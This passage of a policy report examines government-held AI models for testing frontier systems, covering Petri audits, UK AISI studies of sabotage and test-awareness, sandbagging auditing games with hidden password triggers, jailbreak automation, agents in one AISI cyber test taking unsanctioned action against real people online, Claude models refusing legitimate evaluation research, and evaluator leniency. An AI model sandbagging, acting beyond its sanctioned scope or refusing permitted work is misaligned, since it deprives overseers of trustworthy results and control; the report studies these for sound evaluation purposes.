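# Government-held AI models for independent evaluation of frontier systems

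## What evaluators use AI models for, and what it means for a government to hold one

A government-held AI model is one that a state or its testing institute runs on machines it controls. The state may have trained the model itself or obtained a copy of someone else's. Some proposals would have governments hold such models so that they can test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, without relying on tools that belong to the companies being tested.

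Government testing of AI is recent. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025), and the United States has a federal testing centre, now called CAISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justified the British institute on the grounds that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. AISI now tests models before their public release, which is known as pre-deployment testing.

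Some safety claims are hard to check by hand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview, and judged that they posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability. Anthropic also uses existing Claude models to help build later ones. They generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess the alignment of new models, meaning how reliably those models pursue the goals their developers intend. The claim that Claude can be trusted with alignment research is therefore also a safety claim. Anthropic's support for it includes an exercise in which a person and an automated auditing agent together identified three overtly sabotaging agents and flagged neither of two benign models. An outside body that wants to judge how far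 to trust this claim needs to conduct and read a great many conversations with the model, and it often uses another AI model to do so.

### The audited model and the evaluator model

The audited model is the developer's system whose abilities or safety the tester is assessing. An evaluator model is an AI system that the tester uses to write tests, play a user or attacker, grade results or watch a run. The two are easy to confuse because one product can fill both roles, sometimes within a single test. A government needs to secure access to each separately. Even if it has its own first-rate evaluator model, it cannot test a company's unreleased model until the company gives it access. Once it has full access, it may still have no evaluator model except the same company's other products.

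Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is now a common way to run such tests. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes its three parts: an auditor that builds a scenario and conducts the conversation, a target that responds, and a judge that grades the transcript. The target is the model being audited, and the auditor and judge are evaluator models. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. *Inspect Petri* is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and AISI's Red Team.

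Software with a neutral owner can still run on an AI developer's models. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to conduct its Petri conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor in nearly all its experiments. Some researchers use other models in these roles, but Claude models remain a common choice.

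### The jobs in one test

A Petri test begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what to look for, such as whether the audited model flatters its users. People can write the seeds, and Meridian Labs supplies more than 170. The evaluator model turns the seed into a scene by writing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation), inventing tools that the audited model may call, and composing the opening message. People can do all of this too, and domain experts often should for tests of dangerous knowledge, but the evaluator model can produce many variants with little human effort.

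During the simulation, the evaluator model plays the user. When the audited model calls a tool, say to open a file, the evaluator model writes what the tool would have returned, so the file doesn't have to exist. Anthropic lists other things the evaluator model can do, such as rolling the conversation back to an earlier point and trying a different approach. A program can replace the simulated tool results by giving the audited model a real computer system to work in. AISI does this in its cyber tests, and *ANCHOR* (2026) ran commercial coding agents in a live environment where their actions were real. A person or a model must still play the user. *AuditBench* ran 106 seeds three times for each audited model, with up to 15 turns per conversation, or up to 4,770 turns per model. A person could play the user in a sample of those conversations.

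The case for human testers is strongest in attacks on safeguards, which test whether a determined user could get help that the model ought to refuse. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported that expert attackers provided a depth of insight that automated tests lacked, but they were expensive and usually tried each scenario only once. Automation has advanced since then, and in February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, against the best-defended systems. Training the attacking model also seems to help. *ANCHOR*'s auditor was fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further for a particular task, and it drew far more harmful conduct from the audited models than Petri did with an off-the-shelf Claude model. *ANCHOR* also used its own surrounding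 software, so the difference can't all be attributed to fine-tuning. This matters to a government because fine-tuning an evaluator model requires either its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the developer's permission.

When a test has a checkable result, a program can grade it by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key or looking for the "flag", a hidden string that an agent can retrieve only by breaking into the target system. For open-ended answers, UK AISI had language models grade against rubrics written by domain experts, and calibrated the models with human experts' scores. Transcripts make up most of the material to be reviewed. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from running agents based on nine models through 71 hacking tasks. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*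 describes using AI tools on transcripts to catch models cheating in CAISI's own tests. Simple pattern matching can do some of this reading, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* supports both pattern matching and language models, with human labels to check either one. Pattern matching will find a stock phrase of refusal, but it is much less likely to find a deliberate mistake in research code.

The last job is to monitor the run as it happens. UK AISI had built nothing to do this when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. General security monitoring had raised the alarm after the fact. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. By October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*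 (2026), it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Ordinary programs can enforce network controls, but deciding whether a long series of plausible commands adds up to an attack calls for AI. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another.

How capable the evaluator model must be depends on the task. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) cites a finding by Petri's developers that the auditor's ability limits what an audit turns up. The paper also reports running Petri entirely on local models, and one of Petri's standard scores still separated ordinary models almost perfectly from copies with their refusals removed. A modest model on the tester's own hardware can evidently detect a difference that coarse, but this is little evidence about whether the same model could catch careful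 sabotage.

### A worked case: would a model sabotage safety research?

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company would sabotage safety research when it had the chance. They audited Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the evaluator model that ran the simulation in every case. It therefore tested other Claude models, as secondary accounts report, but also GPT-5 and itself. The team says it chose Sonnet 4.5 because it had done best in their early, qualitative comparisons.

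They built on Petri but found its scenes unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake outputs. So they fixed the system prompt and the tools in advance, to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at work inside Anthropic. They got the details by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. Each scenario then combined four settings:

- the aim of the research, which might be to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself, or merely to improve its mathematics;
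- the activity, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the audited model itself or some other model;
- whether the audited model worked alone or with a user.

The paper sorts the scenarios into five sets and reports rates for each, without a total count of scenarios.

The team found no instance of sabotage. A language model graded the transcripts first and flagged a small share of them. People then read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often openly refused the work, especially research that would reduce a model's autonomy or be used in their own training.

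A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the team also measured suspicion. The Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it first reasoned step by step. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. On ordinary coding tasks, no model could distinguish the simulation from logs of AISI's real Claude Code use with more than 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a November 2025 summary that covers only the three Anthropic models, calls the result encouraging initial evidence. It also says the method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages only when confident of success.

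Souly and colleagues report two ways that using Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator could affect these results. Sonnet 4.5 could roll a conversation back when the audited model showed suspicion. The final conversation might then contain no suspicion, or only suspicion that Sonnet 4.5 failed to detect. The team expects this effect to be minor with current models. In another set of scenarios, instructions to look for misalignment led Sonnet 4.5 to turn a harmless mathematics task into one about doing pupils' homework for them. Audited models sometimes refused the altered task, so the evaluator had caused part of the finding. The team removed the instruction and ran the scenarios again.

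Sonnet 4.5 also hindered the researchers' work outside the simulation. It declined to help an AISI researcher format the study's scenario descriptions, on the ground that the research involved deception. It would not help with a second project, which altered transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, until the researcher wrote a justification. The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused that project even with the justification. The team presents these two cases as anecdotes, but they show that a developer's training decisions can affect a government's research through the models it uses.

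The study used no second evaluator model for comparison, so it cannot show whether Sonnet 4.5 was lenient toward other Claude models.

### Ways of holding a model

Most evaluators rely on developer-supplied access to their evaluator models, which means they use a model on the developer's terms, usually through its servers, and the developer can limit or end that use. A government holds a model when it has the weights and runs them itself. It can train its own model, download an open-weight model (one whose weights are available for anyone to download and run), or take custody of a developer's weights, meaning that a company gives it a copy of an unpublished model to keep and run on machines the government controls.

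Four kinds of dependence are at stake, and AISI's experience gives some substance to each.

The developer can cut off access. In September 2025, AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing voluntary collaborations, which either side can end.

The developer can also log any test an evaluator sends to the developer's servers, and could then train a model for those questions, deliberately or by accident. AISI asked for guarantees against logging as early as 2024.

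The provider also sets the terms of use, including quotas, available versions, filters, and what the model will refuse. In AISI's study of hacking tasks, one agent set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30% of attempts. Souly and colleagues had to run one of their comparisons on the released Opus 4.5 because the snapshot they were studying had availability problems. The models in both examples were being audited, but a provider can also filter or withdraw a model that serves as the tester.

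Lastly, the developer's model may share the flaws that the test is meant to find. If similar training gave two models the same flaw, one may grade that flaw as normal in the other. Mistakes that two models tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

Holding the evaluator model removes some of these and leaves others:

| Dependence | Developer-supplied access | Custody of a developer's weights | Open-weight model | State-trained model |
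|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can cut off the evaluator model | Yes | Not the copy in hand; the next model needs a new handover | Not the copy in hand; the next release is the publisher's choice | No |
| Developer can see how the evaluator works | Yes, unless it agrees not to log | No | No | No |
| Developer sets quotas, versions and refusals | Yes | No, apart from conditions in the agreement | No, apart from licence terms | No |
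| Evaluator model may share the audited model's flaws | Yes, most plausibly within one company's models | Yes, exactly as before | Possibly less | Possibly less |

In the three right-hand columns, the government's own compute (the computing power it has for running models) replaces quotas as the limit.

Holding a copy of a model does not remove the flaws it shares with the models it evaluates. A copy of Claude on a government server has the same weights as the one on Anthropic's and would make the same mistakes about another Claude model. Fine-tuning might change some of those mistakes, and a government that holds the weights can fine-tune them if its agreement allows it. An open-weight model from an unrelated company is less likely to share the flaws, though it has others of its own and a training history that the government did not choose. A government chooses the training data only if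 it trains its own model, and even that model could pick up the same errors if it learns from the same public web or from the outputs of commercial models.

The table covers only the evaluator model. To test the audited model well, UK AISI says evaluators need a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, permission to fine-tune, and regular conversations with the developer's technical staff. A government with the best evaluator model would still need all of these from the developer. For example, Souly and colleagues recorded no case of GPT-5 mentioning a test, but they could not see its reasoning, and a different evaluator model would not have changed that.

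A government that holds its own evaluator model can keep only part of its testing private. It can keep its grading rubrics, discarded drafts and the judge's verdicts to itself, but the messages it sends to the audited model still go to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them unless it has agreed not to. Holding model weights prevents this only if they are the weights of the audited model itself. A company might well hand over last year's model for use as a testing tool and keep this year's on its own machines.

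## The case for a model trained by the state

A government that doesn't want to borrow its evaluator model from a company could train its own. The main proposals date from 2023 and 2024, and the idea returned in Britain in the autumn of 2026. George Williamson heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In October he argued that the country needs its own AI because others could cut off the foreign systems it uses (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, has called for an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain might otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). In November CETaS, the Turing's security research centre, published a roadmap for a British open-weight model.

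Sovereignty is a broader aim than evaluation. In *Locked in* (November 2026), the think tank IPPR fears that Britain could lose critical systems, see the economic gains go abroad and be unable to regulate a dangerous technology on its own terms. Only the last of these risks has much to do with testing AI.

The case for a state training its own model to check other people's models combines four arguments from different writers: a state that cannot build advanced AI cannot judge it; building it produces staff who know where a developer's claims are likely to be wrong; officials can trust a model as a judge only if they know where it came from; and nobody abroad can take away a model the state made for itself.

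### Why building might help with judging

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote in *A New National Purpose* (2023) that a government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict". They pointed out that Britain's official advisers had missed the importance of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, Cambridge University and the Turing Institute had hardly mentioned language models. Most of the people who understood these models worked for AI companies, so the state had no disinterested experts to ask.

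This shows that the British state was badly advised in 2023, but not that it had to train a frontier model to become well advised. AISI has since built up expertise by testing other people's models, and the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues is a fair counterexample to the idea that only people who build models can judge them. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because some of a developer's assurances are about training itself, and people who have trained large models have a better idea of what to ask about these. For example, a developer might say that a mistake in the training data did no lasting harm, or that a correction removed a bad habit rather than hiding it.

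Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, make the case for such staff in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They write that public employees who build AI systems "could also evaluate private sector AI services more accurately". That passage is about procurement, where officials who understand the product are less likely to overpay for something that doesn't work. They later argue that the government also needs its own capabilities for safety research, so that public employees and independent nonprofit researchers can build and test frontier models.

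A state that chooses the data and runs the training for its own model also has records of how the model was made. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a June 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the blog Schneier on Security, rejected the option of the US government licensing or buying a company's model, because the public would get no detailed view of the model's inner workings or training and no control over either. The essay was mainly about public services, but the worry applies with more force to a model used as an evaluator. A developer could have trained its model, deliberately or not, to judge certain faults leniently, and a government that rents the model has no training records to search for the cause.

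Having records of a model's training doesn't guarantee understanding the model, though. Blair and Hague themselves remark that the creators of modern AI don't know everything it can do. Anthropic controlled the training of Claude Mythos Preview from start to finish and still found errors in its own processes along the way. A state developer would be in the same position. It could rule out some kinds of tampering, but it would still have to test the model it uses as a judge like any other model.

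Recent evidence supports the fear of losing access. IPPR reports that the United States has restricted access to the most advanced AI in the past and has asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. But a British evaluator model would not have replaced the models that companies were asked to withhold.

Sitaraman and Pascal worry that suppliers could withdraw their services even from the American government, which buys from domestic firms. They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example of how one person can undercut national policy, and they think a contractor might withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputers as a contractor, replied in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He knew of no major technology firm that had done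 this and couldn't picture a successful one trying, since the damage to its business would outlast any president. His argument is some reassurance for the American government, which can also pass laws that bind its suppliers. Britain has less reason to be reassured, because a supplier in California may have to obey an American order even if it wants to keep its British customers.

A government that trained its own model would still depend on others for chips. Sitaraman and Pascal describe the hardware market as a monopoly or close to one, and Lockwood points out that competing chip designers all rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Without new chips, a government could keep running its existing model but might not be able to train the next one.

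### What the proposals would build

Sentinel, the national laboratory that Blair and Hague proposed, comes closest to having the state build models for evaluation. It would develop regulation alongside methods for interrogating and interpreting advanced systems, and would decide which tests to publish and which to keep secret so that later models could not train on them. It would keep Britain and its partners close enough to the cutting edge to judge, for example, whether superintelligent abilities were likely within two years. It would also fund kinds of AI that companies neglect, particularly designs whose workings people can understand.

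Sentinel would build models, but Blair and Hague wanted it to assess frontier AI rather than advance it, and they did not ask for a general-purpose British model to judge other systems. Their report also covers public services, talent and economic growth, but its case for the laboratory is almost entirely about evaluation and control. They wanted to fund Sentinel by winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, whose head is now among those calling for British AI. AISI now does much of the testing they described, but only by agreement with the companies, whereas they expected that Sentinel might one day have legal backing.

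*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the American think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a more drastic plan. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The government would own air-gapped data centres, with no connection to outside networks. Research would fall into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could extend existing models freely. For models somewhat stronger than the best of the day, they would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. They could carry out the largest training runs only in the government's data centres.

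The state would also train models far stronger than companies could afford at the time, to learn what such models can do years before anyone could sell them. It would deliberately train some models to misbehave and study how they fail. The main aim is safety testing, and a lesser aim is to provide models for the government's own office work.

Training models to misbehave works well for evaluation because testers who plant a fault know what an audit should find and can measure whether it does, as *AuditBench* does. A state rarely needs to train a model from scratch for this, since fine-tuning an existing one is often enough. The plan to get ahead of the companies needs far more, and it was based on 2023 prices. The Foundation estimated that training GPT-4 cost at most $200 million and thought several billion dollars would take the government to the limit of what larger models could do. That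 amount is unlikely to buy a lead over the industry now.

Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the federal government build public data centres, train and run models on them, organise public data for the purpose and hire its own experts. Private companies would continue to operate, under rules like those for public utilities. They considered existing American programmes too small and too reliant on industry. For example, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by AI companies.

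They give four reasons why public AI would serve national security. It would bring innovation and independence from suppliers, produce public goods that don't make money, respect democratic rights, and let the state handle the riskiest systems itself. Safety testing falls under the last reason. If superintelligence ever appears, they want public officials in a classified facility to encounter it first, because a company has commercial reasons to release it too soon. Elsewhere they briefly mention judging contractors' products. Evaluation is therefore a small part of their case, and most of what they propose to build would be of little use for it.

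Schneier and Sanders say even less about evaluation. They want a federal programme to develop reusable models that small businesses, nonprofits and individuals could build on, with political oversight and attention to issues such as privacy and carbon emissions. The government would not need to own the chips or data centres. Another essay on the blog, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, likens a public model to public roads and the postal service, which set a standard that private services have to beat. Such a standard would help customers compare products but would not show whether a company's model was safe.

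Defence is another motive. A commentary in Fortune (2026) listed government-led model development as one option for the American military, arguing that the country does not outsource the foundations of its security. Sitaraman has since studied public AI in nine countries with the policy analyst Karun Parek. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists the four approaches they found: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Evidently, not all governments that want "public AI" want to train a model themselves.

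### Staff, machines and obsolescence

Lockwood's main complaint is about staffing. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a mission-driven public workforce to cost less than consultants, but Lockwood answers that no such workforce exists in AI. To match industry pay, the government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns, and even that might not be enough. Ambitious people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and he thinks government, which moves by consensus, offers little of either. People the state trained itself would leave once they learned what companies would pay them.

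Sitaraman and Pascal had anticipated this criticism. They wrote that if public AI forces the government to transform itself by hiring many technical people, that would be a good thing, because its capacity has been weak for too long. That is a good reason to want the staff, but it doesn't explain how to get them. Blair and Hague are more practical. They would exempt Sentinel from ordinary bureaucratic rules, put a technical expert in charge, perhaps the head of a company laboratory, and let it recruit top people freely. For a related government task force, they suggested that industry experts come for a year at a time. Because an engineer on a year's leave may end up judging a past and future employer, they also asked for a code of conduct to limit the industry's influence. Their example of first-rate publicly funded research is Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. Its research is much smaller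 in scale and cheaper than training a frontier model, so Mila is better evidence that a state can hire good evaluators than that it can build a rival to Claude.

Lockwood has experience with government machines, though he says he is not an expert in AI or policy. He considers government supercomputers far less resilient than commercial AI systems. He would love to see a top-ten supercomputer at a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper about it. A public data centre may also stand idle for days or weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget, at a cost no private owner would tolerate.

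Sitaraman and Pascal point to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American push for Covid vaccines, as proof that the government can do hard technical things quickly. Lockwood replies that the state leads where there is no commercial interest, as with nuclear weapons or the moon, whereas AI is already profitable. This is a strong argument against a public chatbot but a weaker one against public evaluation, because a company makes little money from outsiders finding faults in its product. By Lockwood's own test, checking models is a sensible job for a government, even if training them is not. He also favours the arrangement at the national laboratories, which contractors run for the Department of Energy, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge. A government could have an evaluator model run in a similar way.

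The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, predicts that "a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished" (*The government has no business in AI*, Washington Examiner, June 2026). It argues that the government would compete with the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and that future administrations might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. The Institute cites the American tax authority, which recently needed billions of dollars to modernise its systems, and Healthcare.gov, the public insurance website that failed at launch after years of preparation.

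The Institute was answering the journalist Ezra Klein, who had proposed a government model to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator model doesn't need to win customers, and one that is too old to sell might still grade transcripts competently, depending on the test. But defenders of state models disagree about how good the model has to be. Schneier and Sanders accept that a public model might be worse than private ones and slower to improve, but think wider access would make up for this. That is reasonable for a small business that needs a cheap model, but wider access doesn't make up for an evaluator missing what it is supposed to catch. Blair and Hague thought that Sentinel should have enough money to work at the cutting edge or should not exist at all. IPPR doubts that Britain could secure a key position in the AI supply chain alone, even with ambitious reform, and would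 pool Britain's capabilities with those of other middle powers.

The argument about staff depends less on the model staying current, because engineers who trained an outdated model still know a good deal about how training goes wrong. But if a government wants that expertise, it could train a much smaller model and learn most of the same lessons.

### Surveillance, attack and the conflict of interest

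A commercial provider is a check on a government, though an awkward one, because it can see what an agency asks for, refuse some of it and close the account. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to help an AISI researcher was a nuisance, but the same refusal would be welcome if an official wanted help with tracking journalists. The independence that makes a state-trained model attractive also means that nobody outside the government could refuse an agency's requests.

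Using the model for testing adds to the danger, because a model that can attack safeguards and probe computer networks for an evaluator can do the same to a foreign ministry or an opposition party. An official who plans to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, and capable AI agents that obey whoever runs them could replace some of those people. State direction of AI has already served surveillance elsewhere. Schneier and Sanders write that China's government has directed companies such as Alibaba and Huawei to make products that support surveillance.

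Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the American government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they would attach strict privacy rules and independent oversight to any public AI. They expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public system more closely than a private one. Lockwood would prefer privacy rules that also bind companies. A greater problem is that oversight is likely to work worst for the most dangerous systems, because Sitaraman and Pascal would keep those in classified facilities that journalists and most legislators cannot enter. Their public AI would also be designed to serve the military and the intelligence agencies, so nobody would have to divert it from a civilian purpose.

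Blair and Hague fear the opposite concentration of power, in which companies that control advanced AI could become stronger than the state, and they want democratic governments to have their own capability as a counterweight. Defenders can also point out that any government can already download an open-weight model and fine-tune away its refusals, so a state-trained model adds to the danger only to the extent that it is stronger than the open-weight ones. A modest model, held by a testing institute that the law shields from police and intelligence agencies, would add little. But a stronger model is usually a better evaluator, and the case for training a state model is weakest when a free one would work equally well.

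A state with its own model would also be evaluating its competitors. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that public AI will press companies to lower their prices. A government with that aim has a motive to find faults in private models, and its engineers have a motive to overlook any that their own model shares. Companies might then be reluctant to share information with it. Blair and Hague ask developers to give Sentinel their code and other details of their models, but Sentinel would be designing models too. Its role would be to assess the frontier rather than advance it, but this would ease worries about trade secrets only if companies believed Sentinel would stick to that.

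Sitaraman and Pascal describe a public system as free of conflicts of interest. Lockwood calls this absurd, given America's campaign finance rules and the readiness of some people in power to profit from it. He is right that public ownership replaces one set of interests with another, but Sitaraman and Pascal's paper suggests a remedy. American law once barred railways from owning the companies whose goods they carried, because a railway with a coal business would have favoured its own coal. They want similar separations among chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. A government could apply the same rule to itself by separating the office that tests companies' models from the one that builds or promotes a public model. The state's model would then have to pass the same tests, with outsiders marking the results. Sitaraman and Pascal also allow for a public model that only the government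 uses. That would remove most of the commercial motive, but the builders might still favour their model out of pride.

### What the state would still need from the developer

A government that trained its own model could repeat a company's published training method and see what goes wrong, which is difficult with borrowed tools. If the method often produced a model that hid its mistakes, officials would know to doubt a company that used the method and reported no such problem.

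The testers still would not know whether the company's model had the fault. Two runs of the same method can produce different results, and the company's data and later corrections would differ from the state's. To find out, the testers would have to examine the company's model itself. Anthropic's claim that Claude can be trusted with alignment research, for example, is about particular weights. Nobody in government could look inside Claude for signs of deception unless Anthropic provided those weights or ran the analysis for them.

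The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) similarly argues that a government cannot assess the bias, accuracy or legal compliance of the more ordinary AI in British hospitals, welfare offices and councils without each system's weights, training data and decision logic. Lockwood makes a related point, though he opposes state training of frontier models. He writes that these models will stay proprietary unless the government prevents it, so anyone who wants to make them safer will have to work with the companies. He concludes that the government should build trust with industry instead.

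Blair and Hague recognised the problem and proposed several solutions. Companies could pledge to hand over their code and model details, or the law could require it if enough countries agreed. Governments could offer public data in return, or refuse to buy advanced models that had not been through Sentinel's evaluations. The Foundation for American Innovation would compel the companies to take part and to train their riskiest models in government facilities. In both plans, testers get access to the audited model because the state has some leverage over its developer, and a government could use that leverage even if it had never trained a model.

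## The case for government-run copies of existing models

A government can control a model that it did not train. It can download an open-weight model and use it as an evaluator, which an institute with suitable hardware can do at any time. It can also take custody of a company's unpublished weights. Custody requires the company's consent or a law that compels the company to hand over the weights, but it could give the government the same model that is being audited, which the government could not get by training its own.

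### Setting up an open-weight evaluator

The institute starts by downloading the files that hold the weights and checking that they are the ones the developer published. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes how an attacker can edit a model's weights and repost them under the original name on a website that looks genuine. To rule this out, the institute computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the files' contents, and compares it with the one the developer provides. A match shows only that nobody changed the files after the developer published them, so they still contain anything the developer built in.

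The institute then copies the files to its own servers, installs software that loads the weights and generates text, and points a testing tool such as Petri at these servers instead of a company's. The servers don't need a general internet connection. If the audited model runs on its developer's machines, a single restricted connection can carry the evaluator's messages and the model's replies, while the rubrics, notes and verdicts stay on the institute's servers. The hardware cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tests.

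The downloaded model may refuse the work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with AISI's researcher, or may do it badly. Fine-tuning can correct this, usually by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. This doesn't take much data. With one of its two methods, *AuditBench* changed the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in a single pass through 6,000 conversations. Half demonstrated the new behaviour, and half were ordinary chat to keep the rest of the model's behaviour normal. *AuditBench* used the method to plant faults for auditors to find, but an institute could use it with transcripts graded by its experts, or with records of its best human attackers at work.

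Once the evaluator model works, the institute should freeze it, along with the adapter, the software, the prompts and the settings that control the randomness of its output. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows why. The researchers attacked Claude Fable 5 with an open-weight Qwen model that had its refusals removed and ran on their own machines. When they tested Fable 5.1 some months later, they switched to a newer Qwen model because the old one was no longer the strongest attacker available. They kept the attack settings and the judging panel the same, but any difference in results between the two Claude models might still be due to the change of attacker. An institute that keeps its old evaluator can run both versions against the same audited model and measure how much the change matters. A tester who rents a model may find that the provider has already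 retired the old version.

### What the institute gains

Running its own copy of a model gives the institute access to the model's internal workings, as well as privacy and repeatable results. As the model produces each word, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, which whoever runs the model can read or alter. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany deception. The institute could use probes to examine its own judge, although probes have their own problems. It can also plant faults in a copy of the model and practise finding them.

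*Can Open Be Too Open?* also reports that attacks developed with access to one model's weights can work on other models, sometimes unrelated ones. The institute could therefore look for weaknesses in its own copy and try the same attacks on a company's closed model. But a developer that knows which open-weight model the institute uses as a judge can download that model and find out what it overlooks. The developer might even train its own model against the judge, perhaps by accident if the same judge is popular in the industry. The institute can reduce this risk by keeping its choice of model and its adapter secret, but that would make it harder for outside researchers to check its results.

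### Hidden behaviour in a borrowed model

An institute that wants a strong open-weight model may have to accept one from a country it distrusts. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it improved on earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading American models. Kimi solved 56.2% of the tasks on a benchmark of real software repairs, while OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 42.6%. An institute that chose gpt-oss would have had a somewhat less capable model, made by one of the companies it was testing.

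CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A British institute that checked the model only in English would have missed most of the problem. This kind of censorship matters little to whether a model can grade a hacking transcript, but it shows that a model's behavior can depend on features of the input that a tester might not think to vary.

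A deliberate trap would be much harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much harder. Researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team that prepared five models and a blue team that examined them. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during tests. Cedar imitated a much weaker model unless a string of meaningless symbols appeared at the very start of its input. Oak did badly on hacking tasks when the descriptions of its tools had the usual four-space indentation, but performed properly when the indentation was two spaces. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

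The blue team had the raw weights of all five models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and it declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. When the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer, Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two of the five right.

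This is worrying for anyone who plans to certify a foreign model as clean. *Can Open Be Too Open?* adds that detectors often miss tampering that doesn't depend on a trigger (a word or pattern that sets off the bad behaviour), even when they can use the weights. But the game suggests that removing a hidden behaviour may be easier than finding it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance, though training on other tasks, where they were not sandbagging, did not.

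An institute could therefore fine-tune its evaluator on correct examples of the exact job it will do, without first proving that anything is wrong with it. For a judge, these examples would be transcripts graded by experts. They would include transcripts of models from the judge's own developer, where a planted bias would be most likely to show up. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the game used tasks with clear right answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted password may be easier to correct than models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to. An institute would be wise to mix known failures into every batch of transcripts and check whether the judge flags them.

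The risk of using a foreign model as an evaluator also depends on its task. It can do limited harm by writing test scenarios, because people can read them, but it could hide a great deal if it alone decides which of 6,000 transcripts a person will see.

### Venado and the classified networks

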